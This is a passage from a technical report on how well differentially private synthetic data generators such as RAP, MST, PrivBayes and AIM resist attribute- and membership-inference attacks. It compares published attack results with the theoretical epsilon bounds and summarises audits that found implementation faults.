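Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 records from a Californian census survey, with sex as the secret attribute, and on 1,000 records of San Francisco fire-service calls. RAP, a generator that adjusts its synthetic rows until all their three-column tables match the real ones, was the most vulnerable. It has no DP guarantee, so DP puts no cap on the attack's success.

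| Synthetic rows released | Accuracy on census data | Accuracy on fire-service data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

The number of rows matters because each synthetic row is a random draw from the fitted model. In a release of 100 rows, a group may contain only two or three, so its share is mostly due to chance. A million rows reveal the model's shares almost exactly. The 94.8% figure is for a release a thousand times larger than the real table. A hospital that publishes one synthetic row per patient is closer to the middle line of the results table, while a vendor that sells unlimited access to its generator is closer to the last line.

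The size of the release also affects which attack works best. The linear program did better than older attacks at 100,000 rows or more, but worse at 1,000 and 10,000. On 10,000 records from Adult, a census dataset, Golob and colleagues found that it scored 67.9 on income, compared with 69.6 for an ordinary random forest.

### The same attack at an epsilon of 10 and of 100

RAP has a DP version, RAPsoftmax, which chooses its tables at random and adds Gaussian noise to them. On the census data, with a million synthetic rows, an epsilon of 10 and a delta of one in a million, it cut the accuracy of the linear attack by 38.4 points, from 87.4% to 49.0%. With 500 rounds per setting, 49.0% is indistinguishable from chance. The accuracy of two older attacks fell by 31.0 and 28.2 points.

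At an epsilon of 10, the cap on attack success for a 50% baseline is 99.995%, or higher if the guarantee defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a record. If all of the generator's privacy loss came from Gaussian noise, this epsilon and delta would correspond to a μ of about 1.85, and the cap for replace-one neighbours would fall to about 82%. The attacker's success rate stayed at 49%, well below either cap.

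Attack success stayed within the differential privacy cap, as it must, but knowing that epsilon was 10 was not enough to predict whether the attacker would be right half the time or nearly always.

Some of this protection came with a loss of accuracy. Annamalai and colleagues measured the distance between real and synthetic three-column tables on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the census data, the distance was 0.01 for RAP and 0.22 for RAPsoftmax at an epsilon of 10. At an epsilon of 100, RAPsoftmax's distance fell to 0.09, and it still combined accuracy and resistance to attack better than any generator without DP. It had no such advantage on the fire-service data. The guarantee at an epsilon of 100 rules out practically nothing, since it allows an attacker to be wrong less than once in 10⁴³ guesses.

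PrivBayes links columns in a network in which each column depends on a few "parent" columns, and adds noise to the tables that describe those links. Annamalai and colleagues found that attack accuracy also rose with epsilon for PrivBayes, but its releases were less accurate than RAPsoftmax's at every epsilon they tested. Its trade-off between privacy and accuracy was not clearly better than that of the same generator without DP.

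The DP guarantee is the same whether 100 or a million synthetic rows are released, but attack accuracy sometimes depended on the number. The linear attack on RAPsoftmax no longer did, even at an epsilon of 100. For PrivBayes at that epsilon, the best attack's accuracy fell by up to 23.2 points when the release shrank from a million rows to 100. Since accuracy can hardly fall much below 50%, the attack on the larger release must have been right at least about 70% of the time. Publishing fewer rows can therefore reduce the measured risk at the same epsilon.

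### A sweep from 0.1 to 1,000

Golob and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with fourteen attacks, thirteen ways of producing a release and five datasets. Their attacker has only the release and the target's quasi-identifiers, and the hidden attributes keep their true values. Six of the generators are differentially private: MST, AIM, PrivBayes, MWEM-PGM, PrivSyn and PrivateGSD. MWEM-PGM repeatedly measures the two-column table that its current model fits worst. PrivSyn edits a set of records until their two-column tables match noisy targets, and PrivateGSD does something similar with a genetic algorithm.

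Their score weights each correct guess by n divided by the number of people who share the value, where n is the size of the table. In the hospital table, a correct "yes" counts 10,000/1,000, or 10, and a correct "no" counts 10,000/9,000, or 1.11. If every guess were correct, the weights for each value would add up to 10,000 however rare the value is, so the score equals the average of the attacker's hit rates on each value. An attacker who correctly guesses "yes" for 40% of the patients with the diagnosis and "no" for 90% of the others scores 65. Ordinary accuracy would be 85%, lower than the 90% from always guessing "no".

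Always guessing the most common value scores 100/C in a column with C distinct values. This baseline averages only 10.5 over the nine hidden columns of Adult because some have dozens or thousands of values.

In the sweep on Adult, Golob and colleagues drew five separate samples of 10,000 people and averaged the scores of three attacks: a random forest, naive Bayes (which adds up the evidence from each known attribute), and CoBP-RA, their own strongest attack. CoBP-RA starts from the random forest's guesses and adjusts them to fit together. The researchers repeated the comparison for three sets of quasi-identifiers. Raising epsilon from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator and on what the attacker knew. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, and for three of the generators this change was indistinguishable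 from zero.

The rise looks different in the individual columns. These scores are for MST, averaged over five attacks, when the attacker knows age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status.

| Hidden column | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (above or below a threshold) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Relationship within the household | 39.5 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
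| Education, as a number | 22.0 | 56.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Occupation | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Type of employer | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Weekly hours | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The attack scored zero on the other three columns at every epsilon. About three quarters of the increase between epsilon 0.1 and 10 came from the education number, which is a code for the education level the attacker already knows. Most of the attacker's gain from the larger epsilon therefore came from learning which number stands for which level.

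The attacker's success on income, the most obviously sensitive column, barely changed with epsilon. It scored 59.5 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 59.3 at 1,000, against a baseline of 50. For a yes/no column, the score is the average of the two hit rates, which is the same quantity that the cap limits for a 50% baseline. Since MST counts neighbours by add-remove, its cap at an epsilon of 0.1 is about 55%. The attacker exceeded that cap without breaking the guarantee because it learned how income varies with education and marital status from thousands of other people's rows. A cap calculated from a 50% baseline therefore does not limit the attacker's raw success rate.

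### Why the curve flattens

A smaller epsilon adds more noise to the tables a generator measures. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise in MST's tables can hide much of the link between two columns. As epsilon grows, the counts approach their true values and the attacker's guesses improve. Once the noise is small compared with the counts, reducing it further doesn't improve the guesses, because a count of 590 diagnoses leads to the same guess as a count of 600.

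At high epsilon, the release lacks only the patterns that the generator never measured. For example, if MST's tree has no link between postcode and diagnosis, the release will omit a cluster of cases around a polluted site whether epsilon is 1 or 1,000.

Golob and colleagues' measurements of data quality support this explanation. On Adult, the average distance between real and synthetic two-column tables was 0.158 for MST at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.058 at 1, 0.039 at 10 and 0.037 at 1,000. MST had already captured nearly all it could represent at an epsilon of 10.

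Generators that can represent more keep improving for longer as epsilon rises. PrivateGSD's distance fell from 0.067 at an epsilon of 1 to 0.003 at 1,000, and naive Bayes, which relies on these two-column associations, improved against it from 18.9 to 24.6 as epsilon rose beyond 10. AIM chooses larger tables as its budget grows, and naive Bayes gained about 4 points against it between 10 and 100. The random forest gained at most a point against either generator. Golob and colleagues describe the levelling-off as a pattern in the generators they tested, which did not include neural networks trained with DP.

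Their settings may also have flattened the PrivBayes curve. They ran PrivBayes with at most two parents per column at every epsilon. The original design allows more parents as epsilon grows, so it measures more detailed tables and can represent more complex relationships between columns.

### What the target's own row adds

Golob and colleagues computed the train/held-out gap to find out how much of the attacker's success came from the targets' own rows. They used samples of 1,000 people from Adult, gave the attacker every column except income, and averaged the results of three attacks. In the table below, TabDDPM is a diffusion generator, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic rows. Cell suppression deletes the rows of people with rare combinations of attributes and publishes the remaining real rows, so its output isn't synthetic.

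| Release | Score, people in the data | Score, people outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6 | 61.6 | +1.0 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | +1.0 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | −0.1 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 60.6 | 59.8 | +0.8 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1 | 56.5 | 54.4 | +2.1 |
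| PrivateGSD, ε = 1,000 | 59.8 | 58.6 | +1.2 |

Across all six DP generators, the gap in the attacker's accuracy between people in the data and people outside it ranged from −0.1 to +2.1 percentage points, and it did not grow with epsilon. The guarantee allows a much larger gap. PrivBayes defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one record, so at an epsilon of 1, being in the data can cut the attacker's error rate by a factor of at most 2.7. The attacker's error rate was 46.4% for people outside the data, so it could have fallen to 17.1% for people in the data, a gap of 29 points. At an epsilon of 1,000, the guarantee allows an attacker to always be right about people in the data.

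Golob and colleagues say the DP generators do not memorise at any budget, but five samples are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for MST at an epsilon of 1,000 runs from −4.5 to +6.5 points, so a leak of several points could have gone undetected. TabDDPM is still clearly different, with an interval that starts at 10.9 points.

Golob and colleagues also checked whether a small group was more exposed than average by comparing the 10% of people with the most unusual quasi-identifiers with everyone else. Attacks on MST reconstructed the unusual people about as well as everyone else at an epsilon of 1, and 1.3 times as well at an epsilon of 1,000. For TabDDPM, the ratio was 3.4.

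Differences between the generators explain at least part of the contrast between these small gaps and the 87.4% that Annamalai and colleagues' attack achieved against RAP without noise. RAP reproduces every three-column table, whereas in Golob and colleagues' runs, MST, MWEM-PGM, PrivSyn and PrivateGSD measured tables of at most two columns. Two-column tables gave Annamalai and colleagues' linear attack too few equations. Their attacker also had everyone's quasi-identifiers and a million synthetic rows.

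For a generator that preserves many three-column tables, the leak from the target's own row must therefore start somewhere above an epsilon of 10, because the linear attack was at chance at 10 and reached 87.4% with no noise. A generator like RAPsoftmax would presumably approach 87.4% as its budget grew. Golob and colleagues' curve, by contrast, had almost finished rising by an epsilon of 10. A hospital that relied on the flat curve to choose an epsilon of 1,000 instead of 10 could expose its patients to a leak that the curve does not measure.

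### Membership attacks strengthen at high epsilon

Attacks that guess whether a person was in the data also keep improving as epsilon rises well above 10. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) describes the attack that won SNAKE, a public contest in attacking synthetic data. The attacker has the full records of about 201,000 people, some of whom are in the real table, and knows which generator produced the release and its settings.

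The attacker runs the generator's selection step 50 times on random samples of those people to see which tables it usually measures. For each candidate, the attacker then compares how common the candidate's values are in those tables in the synthetic data and in the whole population. If they are more common in the synthetic data, the candidate is more likely to have been in the real table.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain combination of age and occupation. In a real table of 10,000 people, the cell for that combination should contain about 10 people, give or take 3, and knowing that a particular member of the group is in the table raises the expected count by about one. Noise with a sigma of 56 hides that difference, but noise with a sigma of 1 obscures it only slightly, and the attacker can combine such differences across all the tables the generator measured.

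The contest tested attacks on whole households of at least five people. In each of 50 runs, 50 of 100 candidate households were in a real table of about 10,000 people, and the generator released 10,000 synthetic rows. A perfect attack would score 1.

| Generator | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PrivBayes | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

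These scores overstate the risk to one person because each member of a household adds evidence. The guarantee is also weaker for households. For a household of five, an epsilon of 1 becomes an epsilon of 5, which corresponds to a cap of 99.3%, so none of these results comes close to violating the guarantee.

Leakage from MST stopped increasing at an epsilon of 100, plausibly because its tree keeps only 14 of the 105 possible pairs among 15 columns. Leakage from PrivBayes kept increasing. In this setup, PrivBayes could use more parents for each column as epsilon grew, so its tables became more detailed, each cell held fewer people, and one person's presence made a larger difference.

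Later work reduced the computation the attack needs. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, extended it to PrivateGSD and reported that it runs in minutes, while comparable attacks take days. Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi (2025), in *TAMIS*, found that an attacker can recover MST's tree from the release itself. They score every pair of columns in the synthetic rows with MST's formula, without the noise, and keep the highest-scoring tree. The attacker doesn't need to know MST's settings or rerun its selection step, but still needs population data for comparison. On replicas of the contest, this attack matched or beat the contest winner.

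In their 2026 survey, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock attribute the contrast between membership and attribute inference to the size of the task. They argue that membership takes one bit per person, while reconstruction requires many hidden values at once and so reaches the limit of what the generator can represent at a much lower epsilon. That doesn't explain their own result for income, because income is also a single bit and the attacker's score for it was flat from an epsilon of 0.1. A more likely reason is that the two experiments measure different things. The membership attacker depends on the small traces of individual rows that appear when the noise shrinks, because population patterns can't help distinguish a member from a similar non-member. The attribute attacker depends mostly on patterns that survive even heavy noise.

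The choice of attack can also hide the rise in attack success. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ran two simple membership attacks on MST that measure how close a person's record is to the nearest synthetic row. Both performed at chance at every epsilon. The evaluation in *Aim High, Stay Private* relied on an attack of this kind. Such attacks could not distinguish an epsilon of 1 from 1,000 on MST, so the evaluation gives little support for any particular value.

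### Forecasts from epsilon

The effect of epsilon on attack success varies between datasets, so an organisation cannot predict from epsilon alone how much the attack score would change on its own data. When a random forest attacked MST, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 1,000 increased the score by 9.4 points on Adult, by 1.9 points on a US health survey about diabetes (from 42.3 to 44.2, with a baseline of 42.5), and by half a point on a 130-column survey of business owners. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since Adult had 10,000 rows and the other two had 1,000 each.

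The attacker's prior knowledge can affect attack success more than changing epsilon across the whole range tested. On Adult, averaged over all the releases, a random forest scored 12.5 when given three attributes of each person and 28.0 when given six. The choice of attributes also mattered. The forest scored 27.8 with six attributes about work and family role and 24.2 with six standard demographic ones, counting only the columns hidden in both cases. In the health survey, the demographic attributes were more useful.

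### Equal epsilon, unequal risk

For a given generator and dataset, epsilon gives some indication of which releases are safer. In Golob and colleagues' sweep on Adult, every DP generator was safer at epsilon 0.1 than at 10, for every set of quasi-identifiers. Between epsilon 1 and 10, where many organisations set it, attack success with the standard set of quasi-identifiers rose by between 0.3 points (MWEM-PGM) and 3.7 points (PrivateGSD).

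Comparisons between generators are much less reliable. These are the random forest's scores on Adult, where the baseline is about 10.5.

| Generator | ε = 1 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MST | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| MWEM-PGM | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| AIM | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| PrivBayes | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| PrivateGSD | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| PrivSyn | 16.4 | 19.5 |

The attack was more successful against MST at an epsilon of 1 than against PrivSyn or PrivBayes at 1,000, so a buyer who compared only the epsilons would have chosen the release that was easier to attack this way. The attack scored 21.2 against CTGAN, which has no differential privacy guarantee, slightly less than against MST at an epsilon of 1. MST still has an advantage that this score does not measure, because its guarantee limits what the release can reveal about one person's row, and CTGAN has no such limit.

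PrivBayes appears to become safer as epsilon grows, but its results are unstable. It learns a different network from each sample, and at an epsilon of 1,000 one of the five samples produced a release that was much harder to attack. An organisation runs its generator once, so it would not know whether its own release was unusually hard to attack.

Different definitions of neighbours explain little of this spread. They could shift a comparison at an epsilon of 1, where PrivBayes uses replace-one and MST uses add-remove, but at 1,000 every cap is practically 100%. The generators differ in which associations they preserve. MST always keeps the link between education and its numerical code, and Golob and colleagues attribute essentially all of its lead over PrivateGSD on Adult to that one column. They suspect that PrivSyn, which matches two-column tables well, produces rows that are less coherent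 across three or more columns, which would give a random forest less to learn from.

The ranking of the generators also changes with the data. The health survey has no dominant link like the education code. Its columns are mostly yes/no answers, each weakly related to many others. MST's tree keeps few of those relationships, so MST leaked less there than the generators that cover more pairs of columns. At an epsilon of 1,000, the average score of the three attacks was 45.0 for MST, 48.0 for PrivateGSD and 48.1 for AIM. PrivSyn, the safest of the six on the Adult census data, lost its advantage on the health data because the strongest attack there was naive Bayes, which needs only two-column associations.

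## Is the bound loose or are the attacks weak? What audits show

When attacks reveal far less than the guarantee allows, an audit can sometimes show whether the guarantee is too pessimistic or the attacks are too weak. The auditor gives an attacker the advantages that DP assumes, such as knowing every other record, and measures how much the generator then leaks. If the leakage comes close to the stated limit, the limit is tight, and ordinary attackers fail because they lack those advantages. If it exceeds the limit, the software has a fault. If it stays far below the limit, the audit does not settle whether the limit is loose or the attack is weak.

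### How an audit works

The auditor chooses two neighbouring datasets, such as the hospital's table with and without the 52-year-old woman, and runs the generator thousands of times on each. The auditor then uses an attack, often a classifier trained on a separate batch of runs, to guess which dataset each output came from. The auditor counts the correct guesses of "in" (detections) and the incorrect ones (false alarms).

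Suppose there are 10,000 test runs on each dataset, and the attack raises 500 false alarms (5%) and makes 1,300 detections (13%). If delta is negligible, DP allows the detection rate to be at most exp(ε) times the false-alarm rate. The ratio here is 2.6, so epsilon must be at least ln 2.6, or 0.96. For a generator with a Gaussian DP guarantee, the auditor can instead calculate how far apart two bell curves must be to produce the same error rates:

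μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate) = Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.87) ≈ 0.52

These figures could partly reflect luck, so the auditor replaces each error rate with the highest value that is compatible with the counts. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, use Clopper–Pearson limits, a standard method for proportions. (Annamalai also led the coin-flip study.) In the example, the upper limits at 95% confidence are 5.45% for false alarms (α) and 87.65% for misses (β). The formula

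ε ≥ max{ln((1 − β − δ)/α), ln((1 − α − δ)/β), 0}

then gives an empirical epsilon of 0.82, and the same limits give an empirical μ of 0.45. If the hospital had stated an epsilon of 0.5, the audit would have refuted it. If it had stated an epsilon of 1, the audit would show that no cleverer analysis could bring the figure below 0.82.

Ponomareva and colleagues explain why auditors report a lower limit rather than a best estimate. With a finite number of runs, an auditor can always set the attack's threshold so high that it raises no false alarms, which would make the estimated epsilon infinite. However, the lower limit is smaller when an audit has fewer runs. With 1,000 runs on each dataset and the same error rates, the empirical epsilon falls from 0.82 to 0.52.

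The number of runs also limits how large the empirical epsilon can be. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the upper limit on each error rate is still 0.37%, so the empirical epsilon cannot exceed 5.6, even for a generator that adds no noise. Annamalai and colleagues estimate that auditing an epsilon of 10 with this formula takes millions of runs, compared with about 22 runs when the auditor can use μ. Using μ works only for generators whose noise has a Gaussian trade-off function, so it doesn't work for PrivBayes, which adds Laplace noise.

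### Auditing a hidden attribute

An audit of attribute inference uses two datasets that differ only in the target's secret. In one, the woman has the diagnosis, and in the other she does not. This is the coin-flip game again, and the cap on success from a 50% baseline can be turned round. If the attack is right with frequency a, and delta is negligible, then

ε ≥ ln(a/(1 − a))

An attack that is right 60% of the time implies an epsilon of at least ln 1.5, or 0.41. If that 60% was measured over 1,000 rounds, the true rate could be as low as 56.9%, which lowers the empirical epsilon to 0.28. Both figures are replace-one epsilons, so for MST or AIM the auditor has to compare them with twice the stated epsilon.

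Accuracy alone can hide a leak. The attack with 5% false alarms and 13% detections is right 54% of the time, which would imply an epsilon of 0.16, whereas its two error rates imply 0.96. The attack rarely answers "in", but it is usually right when it does. An attribute audit should therefore count the two kinds of error separately, or let the attacker abstain.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) presents an audit that does not interfere with training, so an outside party could run it. In one test, randomised response disguised the labels of a million simulated records, and the attacker tried to guess the true label for only 0.1% of them. The empirical epsilon came close to the true one for values between 1 and 4. Below 1, the audit overestimated the privacy loss because so few guesses gave a noisy estimate. Allowing more guesses fixed this.

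### Six implementations and three kinds of attacker

Annamalai and colleagues ran the first large audit of DP synthetic data software. They tested two implementations each of three algorithms from the 2018 NIST contest (PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a DP version of the two-network design behind CTGAN). For MST and DPWGAN, one was the original contest code, which experts had reviewed. For each experiment, they fitted 10,000 models: 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to test it. Fitting them took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the software.

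The black-box and white-box attackers followed the TAPAS definitions, so of the two, only the white-box attacker saw the fitted model. A third, the active white-box attacker, was used only against neural networks and could also tamper with training. All three knew both candidate datasets. To find the most exposed target, they could run a small trial attack on each of 100 records that looked vulnerable and keep the one where the attack worked best.

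The first experiments used ordinary data, 1,000 records from Adult or from the San Francisco fire-service calls, with an epsilon of 1 or 4. One black-box attack measured the distance from the target record to the closest synthetic row. The other, from the TAPAS toolbox, trained a classifier on the answers to counting queries about the target's attributes. Four of the six implementations leaked far more than their guarantees allowed, because of a fault described below. The contest versions of MST and DPWGAN had an empirical epsilon of about zero at both settings, which could mean that the bound is loose or that the attacks are weak.

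To separate the two explanations, Annamalai and colleagues first built tiny datasets in which one person would have as much influence as possible. The smallest had two records besides the target's, since none of the programs could run on an empty table. Some had only three columns, and in some pairs the target's record appeared once in one dataset and twice in the other. They also fixed which marginals the generator measured, so that the audit tested only the noise. The TAPAS attack now gave an empirical epsilon of 2.64 for Hazy's version of PrivBayes, against a theoretical epsilon of 4, but it still detected no leakage from either version of MST.

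They then gave the attacker white-box access. For MST, the new attack adds up the differences between the model's noisy measurements and the exact values in one of the two candidate datasets. A classifier learns what that total looks like when the candidate is the real source. These are the empirical epsilons on the tiny datasets at a stated epsilon of 4.

| Implementation | Attacker sees synthetic rows | Attacker also sees the fitted model |
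|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0 | 3.22 |
| MST (contest code) | 0 | 2.06 |

The paper's summary gives slightly lower white-box figures for two of these, 3.23 for Hazy's PrivBayes and 3.10 for SmartNoise's MST. With either set of figures, most of MST's apparent safety in the black-box column came from the weakness of the attack, because the generator, the data and the noise were the same in both columns.

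A close audit of DPWGAN required the strongest attacker, who actively interferes with training. A white-box attack based on how confidently the trained network recognised the target's row as real fell far short of the stated epsilon. The active attacker replaced the target's gradient, which is the correction that row contributes at each training step, with an artificial one that had a single nonzero entry. It then checked whether the network had moved in that direction. At stated epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10, this attack reached 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31.

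### Faults that audits found

If an attack succeeds more often than the stated epsilon permits, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, the software does not provide the stated privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues found such violations in five of the six implementations they audited, and in an old version of one of them.

| Software | Fault |
|---|---|
| PrivBayes (both versions), MST (SmartNoise), DPWGAN (Synthcity) | The program reads each column's possible values directly from the real data |
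| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | Some further preprocessing step probably leaks |
| DPWGAN (Synthcity) | The program reuses a random seed, so its noise is the same every time |
| DPWGAN (contest code) | The length of training depends on the exact number of records |
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer 0.1.4) | The program adds too little noise, so the true epsilon is twice the stated one |

The first fault matters for attribute inference. If only one patient in a hospital has a very rare disease, a program that builds its list of possible diagnoses from the table will include that disease only because she is in the table. Anyone who reads the list learns that some patient has the disease, however much noise the program adds to the counts. On ordinary data, the TAPAS attack found violations in 16 of 24 experiments, while the distance attack found seven. In the nine experiments where only the TAPAS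 attack found a violation, it distinguished the two datasets almost perfectly, while the distance attack did little better than chance.

The contest version of DPWGAN had passed expert review. Its fault appeared only when Annamalai and colleagues set the batch size to 1 and epsilon below 0.7, where the program switches to a different method of tracking its privacy budget. That method uses the exact number of records, so training stops at a different point when one person is added. At a stated epsilon of 0.1, the empirical epsilon was 35.8, so the attack could tell the two datasets apart almost without error. The white-box and active attacks had more access but missed the violation, because they examined only one of the two networks and the fault mainly affected the other.

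Detecting smaller faults requires a tight attack. On DataSynthesizer 0.1.4, the white-box attack measured an epsilon of 2.03 when the stated value was 1 and 3.92 when it was 2, so it detected both the error and its size. At a stated epsilon of 4, it detected the error but underestimated its size. At 10, it detected nothing, because the true epsilon of 20 is far above the largest value that 2,000 test runs can measure.

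Annamalai and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in February 2024. By May, two of them had replied. Hazy's library had begun to warn users when it reads column values from the data, but Synthcity's latest version still had both faults. Researchers also audit general-purpose DP libraries, as in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026).

### Tight audits of MST and AIM

The 2024 audit left a gap for MST, from which earlier audits had found no leakage at an epsilon of 1. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, April 2026) closed most of that gap.

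The audit used two datasets. One held ten records with the value 0 in all three columns, and the other added one record with the value 1 in every column. The audit restricted MST and AIM to single-column tables, which makes the two generators identical and leaves only Gaussian noise to audit. It then fitted 5,000 models on each dataset, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.01. The attack was a classifier given both the noisy counts and 50 synthetic rows from each model.

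The empirical μ was 0.43, against 0.45 for the noise the software actually adds. The attacker gained about 17 of a possible 18 percentage points of membership advantage. The stated epsilon and delta convert directly to a μ of 0.53, so the software is a little more private than stated. This is because MST and AIM set their noise level through zero-concentrated DP, and that conversion is conservative. About four fifths of the gap between 0.53 and 0.43 comes from this accounting, and the rest comes from the attack.

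The lower limits of zero in earlier audits came from how the auditor chose the threshold above which an attack's score counts as "in". Picking the threshold that gives the largest estimated μ on the validation runs is unstable, and can produce so many false alarms on the test runs that the lower limit falls to zero. Picking the threshold with the largest advantage avoids this.

The 0.43 may be slightly too high because it is a Bayesian limit with 90% probability, which is less strict than a Clopper–Pearson limit. The delta of 0.01 is much larger than a hospital would choose. At a delta of one in 100,000, an epsilon of 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, and the same number of runs would measure this weaker signal less precisely.

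An audit that fixes the marginals in advance does not test the selection step. The AIM-GDP paper by Ganev and colleagues, from October 2026, audited the whole algorithm, including selection, using the same two datasets and 10,000 models. It measured a μ of 0.50 against a stated 0.53. This is still a simple test of selection, because three columns give only four tables of two or three columns to select from, but it confirms that the new accounting is nearly tight in that setting.

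### What makes the bound tight or loose

For these generators, an attacker with the right data, the fitted model and a good procedure comes within a few percent of the bound, so the bound is not loose in general. When an attack on a real release falls far short of it, the attacker lacks some of these.

Access to the noisy counts matters most for MST. Bell-curve noise hides one person equally well in a count of 3 and in a count of 3,000, so an attacker who sees the noisy counts and knows everyone else's records learns almost as much from a large table as from a tiny one. An attacker who sees only synthetic rows also faces the randomness of drawing those rows. Suppose the hospital's noise has a sigma of 4, the cell for women with the diagnosis holds 600 people, and the hospital publishes 10,000 synthetic rows. Drawing the rows adds variation to that cell with a sigma of about 24, six times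 that of the noise used to calculate the guarantee. In the tiny datasets, by contrast, the noise is much larger than the variation from drawing 50 rows. As with RAP, the extra protection shrinks as the organisation publishes more rows.

The bound is also looser when the attacker doesn't know the other records, as Lowy and colleagues showed for membership inference. Ponomareva and colleagues write that the theory for neural networks trained with DP assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, and that it ignores some of the randomness in training. Without these assumptions the theory would describe real risks better, but nobody could calculate the bound, so measurement would be the only way to estimate it. They also cite evidence that two models with the same epsilon and delta can leak very different amounts if they were trained with different batch sizes, learning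 rates or numbers of steps.

The audits do not show how much each condition contributes on a hospital's own table. The white-box results from 2024 and 2026 all come from artificial datasets with a handful of records. An auditor would need a separate experiment to test whether a typical patient is safe against an attacker who has the fitted model.

### Attackers who see only the release

Most organisations publish rows and keep the model, so auditors also want to know what the rows alone reveal. Ponomareva and colleagues compare auditing the model with auditing a released file. A model audit covers any number of rows the model later produces, while a file audit applies only to that file. But a model audit may also reveal a weakness that no reader of the file could exploit. They recommend the model audit if the model can pass it and still produce useful data.

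For tables, the strongest evidence on release-only attackers comes from generators in general rather than DP ones. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* proposes Gen-LRA, an attack that uses the release and a separate sample of similar people. The attacker fits a simple density model to that sample, fits it again with the target's record added, and checks whether the addition makes the nearby synthetic rows more probable, as it should if the generator has overfitted to the target. Across 1,525 synthetic datasets, Gen-LRA was the best of nine attacks more than twice as often as any other. The attack depends on overfitting, which DP noise suppresses, so its success on other generators doesn't predict how well it would work on MST. It does show that auditors who relied on older release-only attacks were underestimating leakage.

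For text, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audited private evolution, a method in which a public model proposes texts and the private records vote, with noise, on which to keep. Practical attacks gave an empirical epsilon well below the theoretical one, but the gap narrowed when the auditors used datasets of random, high-entropy strings. As in the table audits, unusual data revealed leakage that typical data hide. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) offers a framework for auditing the synthetic data itself, from a single run and for any generator, which suits a hospital that has already published its file.

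*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, September 2026) examines who is exposed by comparing unusual records with randomly chosen ones. The study used clinical notes, social-media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation. It tested three kinds of generator, with epsilons from 0.5 to 4 and without DP. The attacker scored each target in 32 ways, such as by shared phrases or similarity of meaning, and the study reported the best of the 32. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a record from the real data scores higher than one that was not in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

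Without DP, a fine-tuned language model leaked heavily. On three of the four datasets, the best AUC for unusual records was 0.79 to 0.83, and the attack identified 34% to 61% of members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members. An attacker with only the released synthetic data did almost as well as one with reference data or access to the generator. With DP, the average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.59, and the best AUC for each setting was between 0.52 and 0.65.

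Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every epsilon, but choosing the best of 32 scores may explain much of it. Each setting has only 100 releases, about half of which contain a target. With so few, the AUC of a score that carried no information would often be 0.05 away from 0.5, and the best of 32 such AUCs would usually be above 0.55. The results also don't fall as epsilon falls, as real leakage would. On the financial news, the best AUC rose from 0.60 at an epsilon of 4 to 0.65 at 0.5.

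The same doubt applies to their finding that, under DP, a tenth of the records carries about 40% of the remaining leakage. Sun and colleagues calculated this from 19 to 36 records per setting, and they call the evidence for concentration under DP suggestive. If a release leaked nothing and the scores of 30 records were normally distributed noise, the top three would still hold about 42% of the positive total. Noise would also explain why no feature of a record predicted which ones would leak.

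Their best evidence that DP protects unusual records less comes from a test that put unusual and random records in one pool and scored both against the same non-members. On the social-media posts at an epsilon of 4, the AUC was 0.127 higher for unusual records, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attack identified 7% of the unusual members and 3% of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unusual people may well be more exposed than an average audit suggests, but one configuration is not enough to establish by how much.

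### What a membership audit shows about attributes

Nearly all of these audits test membership inference. A theoretical upper bound on membership inference also limits attribute inference, but an audit gives a lower bound on membership leakage, which does not imply a lower bound on attribute leakage. Suppose a generator publishes noisy tables of age and postcode and drops the diagnosis column. A membership audit could reach the stated epsilon, although the release contains nothing about anyone's diagnosis beyond what age and postcode imply.

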